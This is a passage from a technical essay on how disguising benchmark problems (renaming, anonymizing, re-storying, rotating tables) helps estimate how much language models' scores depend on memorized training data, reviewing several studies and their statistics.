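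A little algebra shows what the estimate assumes. Let M be the number of points that memory adds on the original problems and R the number that it still adds after the disguise. Let H be the harm that the disguise does in every other way, by removing ordinary knowledge, making the text harder or damaging the task. Then

- change on seen problems = −(M − R) − H(seen)
- change on unseen problems = −H(unseen)
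- estimate = −(M − R) − [H(seen) − H(unseen)].

The last term disappears only if the disguise, apart from its effect on memory, harms both groups equally. Even then, the estimate covers only the part of the memory benefit that the disguise removes. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for detecting contamination from a model's answers, similarly notes that comparing public wording with a fresh paraphrase measures only the gap between them. If a model recognizes every disguised problem and applies what it remembers, R equals M and the estimate is zero, however large M is.

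GPT-4's prompt for the disguised Iris data still mentioned Iris flowers, so the model may have kept some of its advantage from memory. The total benefit could then be larger than 7.65 points.

### When the disguise is too strong

The same calculation gives very different results for the perturbed and statistical formats. The perturbed format changes only digits and identifiers, while the statistical format also hides what the columns mean.

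| Format | Change, well-known datasets | Change, other datasets | Estimated benefit of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | −4.00 | +0.50 | 4.50 |
| Task | −6.40 | +1.25 | 7.65 |
| Statistical | −14.80 | −14.25 | 0.55 |

The last row would mean that memory hardly mattered if the assumption of equal harm held, but that assumption probably failed. Each format builds on the one before it by removing more clues, so if the task format removed a benefit of 7 or 8 points from GPT-4's memory of the datasets, the statistical format should have removed at least as much.

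Bordt and colleagues also trained logistic regression on every format. Logistic regression doesn't use the meaning of column names, so it should do worse only if the relations in the data have changed. Its average accuracy on the well-known datasets was 87.6% in the original format and 87.4% in the statistical format. A broken task therefore can't explain GPT-4's lower score. The data still contained the information, but GPT-4 had trouble using it from 20 examples.

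That trouble varied by dataset. GPT-4 lost only 6 points on Wine and 7 on Iris, compared with 12 on Diabetes, 18 on Adult and 31 on Titanic. The classes in Wine and Iris are easy to tell apart using the measurements, so a solver can do well without knowing what the columns mean. None of the four datasets in the comparison group is that easy. If we drop Wine and Iris, the estimate for the statistical format rises from 0.55 to about 6 points. That number deserves little weight, because we chose the datasets after seeing the results and Titanic dominates the average, but the change shows how much the estimate depends on which datasets are compared.

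The estimate of memory's effect also depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original score. GPT-4 lost 17% of its original score on the well-known datasets and 21% on the others, which would suggest that memory hurt its performance. The estimate for Llama 3.1 70B is negative even in percentage points. Its accuracy in the statistical format fell by 7.8 points on the well-known datasets and by 13.0 on the other four, so memory would have lowered its score by about 5 points. It is much more likely that the two groups weren't comparable.

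A fifth comparison dataset, Spaceship Titanic, is not in these averages. It describes an invented event, and Bordt and colleagues say its scores did not show the usual drop in the statistical format. Including it would reduce the comparison group's average drop and raise the estimate for GPT-4 above 0.55.

The heaviest disguise therefore doesn't necessarily give the cleanest measurement. The task format was more useful here because it barely lowered GPT-4's score on unfamiliar data.

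### Finding a fair comparison

The best comparison is an unseen problem that closely resembles the seen one. Bordt and colleagues have one such pair, Adult and a newer census income dataset that other researchers had built to be similar. Both ask the solver to predict income from census records. In the task format, GPT-4 lost 2 points on Adult and 1 point on the newer data, so the estimated benefit of memory is 1 point, with a standard error of about 2. This fits the memorization tests, in which GPT-4 could continue Adult's opening rows but couldn't complete any random ones. The average of 7.65 points would mislead someone interested in Adult.

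The unseen problems must also be new to the model. The version of GPT-4 that produced these accuracies had training data up to December 2023, so it may have seen the newer census data, which came from a 2022 survey. GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorized the rows, but it could list the columns of the FICO dataset. If it had also benefited from memory on the comparison datasets, subtracting their losses would make the estimate too small. On average, accuracy on these datasets did not fall in the task format, which suggests that this wasn't a serious problem.

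Another approach is to keep the problems the same and compare models whose training data ended before a benchmark's release with models whose training data ended after it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found that, in the available data, this comparison did not isolate the effect of contamination. Most benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean reference. Newer models also tend to be more capable, so they may do better on an old benchmark even without exposure to it. A stable effect appeared only with a benchmark released near the middle of the range of training cutoff dates, where the clean and exposed models overlapped in ability.

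The four-way comparison can use a score other than accuracy. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a regularly updated collection of questions about pictures, compares a model's confidence on original and paraphrased questions. Confidence may fall even when the answer stays the same, so this could reveal a smaller effect than accuracy would. The confidence of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped less on the newer collection than on the older MMBench. This suggests less memorization, but paraphrasing changes only the text, so the test could miss a picture that the model has memorized. The questions in the two collections may also differ in how easy they are to paraphrase.

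### What removing names can cost

When a tester has no unseen problems, it helps to know how much a disguise usually lowers scores. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) measured this for names in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*. They gave five models the questions from 11 benchmarks before and after replacing people, places, products and amounts of money with labels. "London", for example, became a numbered location label that stayed the same throughout the question. They put the original names back into the models' answers before scoring.

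Averaged over all models and benchmarks, scores fell by 5.1 percentage points. Most of this drop came from one benchmark, RGB, in which the model has to find and combine facts from several documents. Scores on RGB fell by 35 points on average. Without RGB, the average drop was 2.1 points.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | −0.8 |
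| ARC | School science | −1.2 |
| MedQA | Medical questions | −4.4 |
| MMLU-PRO | Academic and professional questions | −6.4 |
| RGB | Finding facts in documents | −34.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common errors | +3.8 |

The number of names in a question did not predict the drop in score. MuSR's stories contain 67 names and other details on average, close to RGB's 79, but scores on MuSR barely changed. A solver doesn't need the suspects' names to identify a murderer, as long as it can tell the suspects apart. GPT-4o mini scored 0.52 on MuSR when Deußer and colleagues replaced every name with the same blank marker, and 0.70 when they used numbered labels. A tester who renames a dataset's columns should likewise give each one its own label. Telling the model that the text was anonymized made no clear difference.

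A simple replacement can easily break a question. One example asked what causes a solar eclipse, but the labels had replaced both "Earth" and "Sun", so several answers looked plausible. Another asked whether the price of the euro had risen between two days, but both prices were hidden, so nobody could know.

Scores could also rise for bad reasons. In one medical question, the labels hid three of the four possible answers. The model chose the only one still visible and received full marks, even though the reference answer was one of the hidden three. On TruthfulQA, scores rose for four of the five models. The team suggests that specific names had triggered false associations and that removing them helped. That is plausible, but the medical example shows why a tester should read some of the answers before accepting such an explanation.

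Deußer and colleagues also found that the two strongest models lost the most, about 7 points each, and suggest that these models rely more on specific names. The weakest model lost only 2.3 points, but it scored zero on two of the benchmarks, where its score could not drop.

The study didn't compare seen and unseen questions, and the benchmarks had been public for some time. The average drop of 2.1 points may therefore include some loss of memorized answers as well as the ordinary effect of removing names. The study also left out coding and mathematics because they rarely contain personal details. The result is still a reason not to treat a drop of 2 points on a renamed problem as evidence of contamination.

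### Twenty remedies compared

A more controlled approach is to contaminate a model deliberately and see whether a disguise removes the resulting advantage. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* for 20 ways of changing test questions, using ten models and five benchmarks. They started with 14 models and kept the ten that three detection methods found uncontaminated on every benchmark.

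They then trained each model on the test questions in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed the questions with 20,000 other examples and trained once on the mixture. For intensive contamination, they trained three times on the questions alone. They also checked that the training raised scores on the original questions without damaging the models' general abilities.

Sun and colleagues argue that comparing total scores is not enough. Suppose a clean model answers the first two of five questions correctly. After contamination, it answers only the fourth and fifth correctly on a disguised version. Its score is 40% both times, which looks like a successful disguise, but the new test apparently measures something else. They therefore compare results question by question:

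- fidelity = 1 − the share of questions on which a clean model's result changes when the question is disguised
- resistance = 1 − the share of disguised questions on which the model's result changes after it trains on the originals.

A "result" here means whether an answer is right or wrong. Low fidelity suggests that the disguise changes the difficulty (H), and low resistance suggests that memory of the originals still matters (R). Leaving a question unchanged gives perfect fidelity but no resistance, while replacing a mathematics test with a history test might give high resistance but almost no fidelity.

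The table shows some of their results for MMLU, the collection of exam questions mentioned earlier, averaged across the ten models.

| Change | Fidelity | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, intensive contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Add typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Translate into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
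| Shuffle the answer choices | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translate into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA, a combination of six changes | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Write a related question that tests analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Write a related question that tests recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Synonyms and typos barely changed resistance to contamination. MPA, which adds background text, rewrites the question and changes the answer choices, did somewhat better. After mild contamination, the model's result changed on 9.9% of MPA's questions, compared with 11.8% of the originals. But MPA also changed a clean model's result on 31% of the questions, which is far more than the 1.9 percentage points by which it reduced the effect of contamination.

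No change that tried to keep the meaning gave significantly better resistance than the original questions on all five benchmarks. Newly written questions were much more resistant on the two benchmarks where the team tried them, but their fidelity was low. For example, a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction became a request to compare that reaction with others of the same type. In another case, MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer incorrect.

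The fidelity figures may make some changes look worse than they are. Shuffling the answer choices shouldn't make an exam question harder, yet it changed the clean models' results on 19% of MMLU questions. These models had 3 to 34 billion parameters and were probably guessing on many of the questions, so a new order would change which guesses were right. Fidelity therefore measures a model's instability along with any change in the task. A tester could estimate that instability first by making a trivial change to the questions and counting how many results change.

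Resistance has a similar weakness because it counts every changed result, including right answers that become wrong. Training on test questions may also teach a model the format or improve its knowledge of the subject. Some changed results on disguised questions may therefore come from this learning rather than from remembered answers.

RepliQA, a benchmark of questions about fictional people and places, was an exception to the general pattern. Translating the questions into Chinese gave a fidelity of 0.962 and raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966. Resistance probably rose because the models had to memorize arbitrary facts, which they could not easily retrieve in another language. The high fidelity may be less impressive than it looks, because a clean model that gets most of the questions wrong in English will probably get them wrong in Chinese too. The result agrees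 with what Spiesberger and colleagues found for logic puzzles, which also have specific answers to memorize.

### Choosing what the model sees

Bordt and colleagues write that, ideally, they would have chosen at random which datasets to insert into the training data. Then any difference between seen and unseen datasets, other than exposure, would be due to chance. Developers of large commercial models are unlikely to let outsiders do this, but researchers can do something similar by training smaller models further.

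*CleanScore* leaks some benchmark questions to a model and withholds others. Its study of ARC shows why a tester should first check that the leak worked. Before the experiment, *CleanScore* required the model's score on the leaked questions, in the wording used for training, to improve by at least 5 points relative to its score on the withheld ones. Instead, the model did 22 points worse on the leaked questions. It had gained no advantage that a paraphrase could remove, so *CleanScore* discarded the scores on paraphrased questions. A tester working with a commercial model can't run this check, because there is no version of the model without the exposure.

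Looking only at questions that the model learned to answer after the leak can exaggerate how much the memory carried over, because a question that improves in one wording is likely to improve in another even without a leak. In a study of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, there were 25 such questions, and accuracy on fresh versions of them rose by 40 points. Most of that rise came from the selection, and the remaining difference of 15 points was not statistically significant. The Reveree experiment had a related problem, because it retested only the security puzzles that an agent had already solved.

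*LeakScale* (2026) makes the groups more comparable. It attaches private information that a model can't work out to public tasks, then divides the tasks into two balanced halves. One copy of the model trains on the information for the first half, and another copy trains on the information for the second. For every task, one copy has therefore seen the private information and the other hasn't, which avoids having to compare a table of flowers with a table of credit records.

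The exposure changed the models' scores, and the effect persisted through changes to both the surface and the structure of the tasks. This is good evidence that a disguise can leave some of the benefit of memory in place. But the experiment used artificial associations and questions with four possible answers, so we can't infer from it how much of the benefit of a Kaggle recipe would remain when an agent has to write the whole program.

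## Familiar problems under a new story

A tester can also replace a problem's whole setting, for example by changing the Titanic problem into one about a factory fire. The names and story change, but the method that solved the original still works if the solver thinks of using it.

People often don't think of a solution they already know when the problem comes with a new story. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumor with rays, when any ray strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Some of the students had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. Most of these students didn't apply the general's plan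 to the tumor until the experimenters hinted that the story might help, and then most did. They remembered the story but hadn't noticed that it was relevant.

A new story hides a known problem from a language model only if the model fails to connect the disguised version to the original. A lower score alone doesn't show that this happened.

### Golfers in a zoo

*Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models* (Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider, 2024) compared a misleading story with no story. It used constraint problems, in which the solver must find values that satisfy a list of rules. In Social Golfers, for example, golfers play in groups of a fixed size each week, and no two golfers may share a group more than once. A person writes these rules in a language called MiniZinc, and a conventional program searches for a schedule.

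The search can take hours, so experts add rules, called streamliners, to narrow it. One streamliner for Social Golfers assigns golfers to the first week's groups in numerical order. This should leave a solvable problem solvable, because the golfers' numbers are arbitrary. Other streamliners may rule out every solution.

The team built a system, StreamLLM, that asks a language model for streamliners:

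1. It gives the model the MiniZinc file and asks for five extra constraints.
2. It tries them on 15 small cases that take less than ten seconds each without help.
3. It repeats this for ten minutes, in some runs telling the model how its earlier suggestions did.
4. It keeps the three constraints that work best as a set and tests them on at least 50 larger cases, which take between ten minutes and two hours without help.

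The models were the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of the seven problems came in three versions, as the table shows for Social Golfers.

| Version | Names in the file | Comments in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Golfer, Group, Week | Whatever remained after the team cut excessive documentation |
| Disguised | Animal, Habitat, Season | A paragraph about zookeepers who rotate animals among habitats so that they mix |
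| Obfuscated | Arbitrary labels such as id8, id12 and id5 | None |

Some runs on the originals cut solving time by 98% or more for Social Golfers, car sequencing (ordering cars on an assembly line) and hypergraph coloring. Averaged over the seven problems, GPT-4o did slightly better on the disguised versions than on the originals, and Claude did slightly worse. The team ran its main experiment only twice, so these small differences may be chance. The system did worse on average on the obfuscated versions than on either the originals or the disguised versions.

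This design helps to separate two explanations that renaming alone cannot. The disguised and obfuscated files both lack the word "golfer". If the models had needed that word to recall a known streamliner, they should have done badly on both, but they did badly only on the obfuscated files, where the names meant nothing. The zoo story misleads about where the problem came from but describes its rules correctly, so a reader can work out that an animal can't be in two habitats in the same season. Names like id8 and id12 give the reader no such help.

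The disguised file also has a paragraph explaining the problem, so some of its advantage over the obfuscated file may come from that explanation and not from the names. A fourth version, with meaningless names and a plain description of the rules, would have shown how much.

Voboril and colleagues conclude that the models don't only copy streamliners they have seen. The zoo result is weak support for this, because a model might recognize the Social Golfers problem behind the zoo story, and the team doesn't report checking for that. Hypergraph coloring is better evidence, since the team knew of no public constraint model for it. The team also tested streamliners published by an earlier project, which had designed them for different software. These saved only 3% to 21% of the solving time on three of the problems, so copying them could not explain savings of 98%.

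Memory remains a plausible explanation for Social Golfers itself. The team had removed extras from the public file, and these may have included constraints much like the one that fixes the first week. A model that remembered the file could have put them back.

### When the new story changes the task

Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, found much larger losses on some of the same problems. They took the first ten problems in CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems, and added Sudoku. GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each had one attempt to turn an English description into a MiniZinc file. The researchers rewrote each description twice, first with a new setting and then with both a new setting and a distracting sentence. The table shows how many of the 11 problems each model represented correctly. A file could count as correct despite errors in some constraints,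 as long as it clearly addressed the right problem.

| Model | Original | New setting | New setting and distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Pellegrino and Mauro suggest that the models relied on memorized formulations. But five of the eight additional failures in the "new setting" column came from two problems, and the rewriting may have made both less clear. The rewritten car sequencing problem was about manufacturing knapsacks and included the phrase "a certain number of different knapsacks". All three models interpreted this as one total, but the problem needs a separate number for each type. The other problem was about scheduling secret shoppers, and the researchers had removed some calculations that probably helped the models interpret the rules.

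Their own check for contamination doesn't clearly show that the models relied on memory either. They gave each model the first half of each original description and asked it to complete the rest. In 13 cases, a model could complete the description and had solved the original problem, and it failed in the new setting in four of them (31%). In another 17 cases, a model had solved the original but couldn't complete the description, and it also failed in four (24%). The difference is too small, and the cases too few, to suggest that the new setting hurt performance more on familiar problems.

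The distractions are even harder to interpret, because some arguably changed the task. Social Golfers became a problem about assigning scientists to teams, and the added sentences said the coordinator wanted each team to be as interdisciplinary as possible. All three models added a rule about this, as a human consultant might well have done. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that they can't guarantee their versions are equivalent or equally difficult.

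StreamLLM avoided this problem by giving the models a file that already contained the exact rules. The car sequencing file lists the required number of cars for each configuration, so no choice of names could turn that list into a single total. Explicit mathematics seems to have protected the English descriptions in the same way. One CSPLib problem asks for a sequence of +1s and −1s that minimizes the sum of the squares of

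Cₖ = S₀Sₖ + S₁Sₖ₊₁ + … + Sₙ₋ₖ₋₁Sₙ₋₁.

Pellegrino and Mauro turned the sequence into a musical rhythm but kept the formula, and the models did as well as before. The scoring formula and data files provide a similar safeguard when someone disguises a Kaggle competition, because they leave less room for errors in the new story.

The models sometimes named the original problem. GPT-4 recognized Sudoku in a puzzle about chess queens wearing different garments. DeepSeek-R1 recognized the Golomb ruler, a set of marks in which every pair is a different distance apart, in a task about placing signal beacons along a path. A distraction in the task mentioned that beacons vary in range and cost, and the other two models added a rule about cost. Because it had recognized the problem, DeepSeek-R1 kept to the original version. If cost had really been part of the new task, relying on recognition would have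 led to a wrong answer, as with the look-alike exercises that Sendyka and colleagues wrote.

### Textbook problems in everyday settings

In *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) took more care to keep the task the same. They generated random cases of three classic optimization problems and presented each case in textbook language and in three everyday settings, which they call costumes. Graph coloring, for example, means finding the fewest colors that can label the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. In one costume, the points are friends, the connections are past romances, and the solver must plan as few birthday parties as possible without inviting two exes to the same one.

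They also made inverted versions, which keep the textbook language but reverse a rule, so that unconnected points cannot share a color. They adjusted the numbers or connections in each case to keep its difficulty the same.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model found the best possible answer by writing a program that calls a standard solver. Of the paper's methods, this is the closest to how an agent works. The costume figures are averages over three settings.

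| Problem | GPT-4o: textbook | GPT-4o: costume | GPT-4o: inverted | DeepSeek-R1: textbook | DeepSeek-R1: costume | DeepSeek-R1: inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 | 91.3 | 97.1 | 51.3 |
| Knapsack | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Traveling salesman | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 | 82.0 | 76.4 | 71.3 |

The disguises lowered the score of GPT-4o (August 2024 version) by about 30 percentage points on average. The average score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, did not drop. GPT-4o's drop also depended on how it solved the problems. When it followed a worked example and reasoned in words instead of writing a program, its graph coloring score fell by only about 5 points.

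DeepSeek-R1 apparently did well because it recognized the disguised problems. It named the textbook problem in about 70% of its responses, and Duchnowski and colleagues report that it solved the everyday versions by identifying the underlying problem and using a method for that. On the inverted versions, it often remarked that the task was not the textbook problem. The largest loss in its half of the table therefore came when the task itself had changed, not just its description, and the familiar method no longer applied directly.

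The team also gave the models a version of Gick and Holyoak's hint by starting each prompt with the name of the textbook problem the task seemed to resemble. This helped the standard models in a few conditions, but in most of them the gap between the textbook and other versions remained. The students had only needed to be told about the connection, whereas these models still had trouble after being told. Their lower scores on disguised problems are therefore poor evidence that the disguise had hidden the source. A tester can run the same check by telling the model the source of a disguised problem and seeing whether the score recovers.

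### Planning without familiar names

The best evidence on newer models comes from planning, where researchers have been hiding the names in problems for several years. In Blocksworld, a robot must rearrange stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words. It has deceptive and non-specific versions, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). The words listed in *AlgoPilot* (2026), such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome", are deceptive because they suggest a fight. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses non-specific labels, replacing "stack" with "act3" and the relation "on" with "pred7".

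StreamLLM's zoo story shows the reader how the parts of the problem fit together. Even the deceptive words in Mystery Blocksworld don't do this, because its rules make no sense as an account of a fight.

Early language models failed almost completely on such versions, and researchers often cited this as evidence that the models couldn't plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show how much has changed. They took eight types of planning problem from a 2023 competition, including Blocksworld, and generated 45 new tasks of each type, some with hundreds of blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a conventional program checked their plans. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each solver completed.

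| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 | None |

Removing all the names made little difference to the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model. The tasks were new, so it could not have memorized the plans, but it could have known a method. In Blocksworld, for example, it often put every block on the table and built the required stacks from there.

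Gemini also shows its reasoning, so Corrêa and colleagues could check whether it recognized the problems. It consistently identified four of the eight types from their rules alone. It recognized Sokoban, for example, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, although every word was a random string. It never identified the other four. This gives a rare comparison between recognized and unrecognized problems under the same disguise:

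| Problem types | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | 104 | 97 |
| Not recognized: Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner | 141 | 134 |

Gemini lost seven tasks in each group. These equal losses support Corrêa and colleagues' conclusion that its ability isn't just recall of known problem types. But the groups may differ in other ways. If the first four types were harder to solve without names, recognizing them might have prevented larger losses.

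Gemini still wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were missing, in some cases reaching its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar increase for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. Its successful solutions to Mystery Blocksworld typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for ordinary Blocksworld. A tester who sets a tight limit on an agent's time or tokens may therefore see a drop in score that would disappear under a looser limit.

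### Disguised problems as training material

Developers have begun to produce disguised problems in bulk, mainly to train models. *CoDiQ* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model makes a mathematics or programming problem harder, up to eight times in a row. The system stops when a new version is easier than the last or seems unsolvable. The instructions for one of its six strategies, "theorem disguise", tell the model to choose a well-known algorithm, remove every technical term that hints at it, and invent a story that points to a tempting but worse approach.

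The examples in the instructions don't always follow this advice. One supposedly disguised problem asks whether a graph is "bipartite", a standard technical term. The strategy also usually produces a new problem, whereas a disguise must preserve the old one.

The collection contains 44,000 sequences of questions, and three experts judged 82% of a sample to be sound. After training on some of these sequences, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 70.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 64.3% after similar training on the unmodified problems. Peng and colleagues don't separate the effect of theorem disguise from the effects of the other five strategies, so the gain doesn't show that the model got better at recognizing problems disguised by stories.

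Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, keep closer to the original problems. A language model reduces a Codeforces contest problem to its mathematical core and works the core into a passage from an educational text. The researchers then run the accepted solution to obtain the correct answer for particular inputs. The solver has to find that answer by reasoning, without writing a program. Before training, they compared a Qwen3 model's results on several versions of the problems, in percent:

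| Version | Tried to write code | Correct | Correct when it wrote no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contest problem | 38.7 | 23.8 | 27.2 |
| Background story removed | 29.9 | 34.4 | 36.0 |
| New story | 0.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the contest format had prompted the model to reconstruct memorized programs, and that the new story prevented this. The model did stop writing code, but contest problems normally require a program, so writing one doesn't prove that the model remembered it. The change in behavior also explains little of the improvement. If the model had written no code on the originals and kept its 27.2% accuracy, its score would have risen by only 3.4 points, rather than the actual 18.4. The new versions were probably also easier to follow.

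Training on story problems helped with others of the same kind. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised Qwen3-8B's score on the team's own story problems from 41.2% to 52.2% when it trained on story problems, but only to 45.8% when it trained on the raw contest problems. Training on the story problems may have taught the model to find the mathematics in a narrative, or just made it used to long narrative questions.

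If the training does teach models to find the mathematics, it could make new stories less effective as disguises. Neither team measured this, so it is an inference. A model that has practiced extracting a familiar algorithm from thousands of stories may start to look for one without a hint, something most of Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do. Its scores on disguised problems would then rise partly because it recognized them more often, and testers could infer even less from a small drop in score than they can now.

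The skill might not carry over fully to machine learning problems, where the solver must connect the story with a dataset as well as an algorithm. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on original problems and another on the same problems under new stories. They could then give both copies disguised Kaggle competitions and compare how often each identifies the original competition.

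## Why a disguise that keeps the structure leaves the solution usable

Some of the models in the last section solved problems whose story had changed completely. A disguise that keeps the problem's structure can't rule this out, because every known solution still works once someone translates it. The disguise can only make that solution harder to find.

### Undoing the disguise

Let D be the original dataset and T the disguise, so that the solver receives T(D). T is reversible if some procedure U turns the disguised data back into the original:

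U(T(D)) = D.

A disguise may also change the labels, as when "survived" becomes "escaped". Let V translate predictions from the old labels into the new ones. T preserves scores if translated predictions always get the same score as the original predictions.

Now take any known solution s, meaning a program that reads the data and returns predictions. The solver can undo the disguise, run s and translate the result:

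V(s(U(T(D)))) = V(s(D)).

The right-hand side is the original set of predictions with new labels, so it gets the same score. If the Titanic problem were disguised as a factory fire, the solver would rename the floor column "Pclass", run a public Titanic notebook, and change "survived" to "escaped" in the output.

Anyone who finds a better solution to the disguised problem can also convert it back into an equally good solution to the original, so the best possible score is the same for both. A tester can therefore rank an agent on the human leaderboard. But any reversible disguise that keeps the leaderboard valid also leaves its winning entry usable.

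A solution may still work when the disguise can't be fully reversed. Nobody can restore the original order of shuffled rows without a copy of the data, but most programs don't use the order. If a tester deletes the ticket numbers from the Titanic table, a program that never read them will work as before. Of the altered tables that Silvestri and colleagues made, the ones with swapped categories are reversible because each category stands for exactly one other, but the resampled ones are not.

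What a disguise can change is the cost. The solver has to think of s, work out U, and run both. Running them is usually cheap, and working out U can be cheap too. Bordt and colleagues print five Iris flowers in both their task format and their statistical format, which hides the column names and standardizes the numbers. The first two flowers have sepal widths of 3.43 and 2.89 in the task format, and −2.76 and 1.30 in the statistical format. The straight line through these two points is

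X2 = 23.03 − 7.52 × sepal width.

For the other three flowers, this formula gives −1.79, −1.11 and −3.29. The printed values are −1.73, −1.12 and −3.34, and rounding can explain the differences. So a solver that remembers two rows of a table, and can match them to their disguised versions, can recover the whole column. Many models have memorized the opening rows of famous tables, which is another reason to shuffle the rows.

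### Recipes that need no undoing

Some methods give the same predictions on the disguised data as on the original, so the solver doesn't have to work out U.

A decision tree is an example. It predicts by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about one column at a time. On Iris, the question "Is the petal longer than 2.5 cm?" separates the 50 setosa flowers from the other 100. After a tester standardizes the column, the question "Is X3 greater than −0.71?" separates the same flowers. Any rescaling that keeps the values in order leaves the same splits available, and so does changing the order of the columns. (If the rescaling is uneven, a few new flowers that fall between two training values may end up on the other side of a threshold.)

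Nearest neighbors, a method that copies the label of the most similar rows, ignores a different operation. Suppose a tester rotates two columns by an angle θ:

new₁ = x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ

new₂ = x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ.

If two rows differ by d₁ in the first column and d₂ in the second, the squared distance between them after the rotation is

(d₁ cos θ − d₂ sin θ)² + (d₁ sin θ + d₂ cos θ)² = d₁² + d₂²,

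which is the same as before. Every row therefore keeps its neighbors, although none of the original values remain. The random mixing of columns in Garnelo and Czarnecki's experiments is a looser version of this operation.

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) defines a learning method as rotationally invariant if training it on rotated data and testing it on a rotated row always gives the same prediction as training and testing it on the originals. If the method involves chance, its predictions must have the same probabilities in both cases. Ng proves that one form of logistic regression is rotationally invariant and lists several other methods that are. The table combines his examples with the two above.

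| Method | What it ignores | What can change its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Column order; rescaling that keeps values in order | Rotation |
| Nearest neighbors, with ordinary distance | Column order; rotation | Stretching one column more than another |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights | Column order; rotation | Stretching one column more than another |
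| Logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero | Column order; reversed signs | Rotation; stretching one column more than another |
| Neural network with several layers | Column order; rotation, if its random starting weights favor no direction | Stretching one column more than another |

Many recipes also begin by standardizing every column. This cancels any change of units the tester made, such as pounds to pence, so the weaknesses in the last column often don't matter.

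### What a rotation does to the ranking

Rotation would hide a table much better than renaming its columns, but it doesn't affect all methods equally. Ng proves that ignoring rotation has a price when most columns are irrelevant. For any rotationally invariant method, there is a problem in which a single column determines the label, and yet the number of training examples that the method needs grows at least in proportion to

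n / ε,

where n is the number of columns and ε is the error rate that the method has to reach. The intuition is that the method can't treat the relevant column as special. If it could learn quickly from that column, it would have to learn equally quickly from any mixture of the columns, and there are too many mixtures to tell apart with few examples. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty isn't rotationally invariant, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of n.

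Ng compared the two penalties on simulated data with 100 training examples and one relevant column. With 1,000 columns, the L1 version still made few errors, while the L2 version approached the 50% error rate of random guessing. Ng's theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that rotation matters this much on an ordinary table.

Later experiments suggest that rotating the data often does matter. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found that tree-based models did better than neural networks on the original tables but worse than them after random rotation. The paper's explanation is that each column of a table usually means something on its own, such as age or weight, and rotation mixes columns with very different properties. *TabPFN* (2022), which describes a neural network for classifying small tables, reports that methods based on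 boosted trees are highly sensitive to rotation. The network is less sensitive, but it also does better without rotation.

Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, are standard in winning Kaggle solutions. A solver that applies them to a rotated table will probably do worse than the people who applied them to the original. The public solution would still work if the solver rotated the table back. For a table with d columns, this requires d rows whose original values the solver knows, none of them a linear combination of the others. Iris therefore needs only four such rows, while a table with 100 columns needs 100. Rotating a table leaves the best possible score unchanged in principle, but makes the leaderboard misleading for any solver that doesn't undo the rotation.

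### Recipes that depend on meaning

A disguise most affects recipes that use what the data mean, such as extracting titles from the Titanic passengers' names. The title "Master", for example, marks a young boy, which is useful when the table doesn't give his age.

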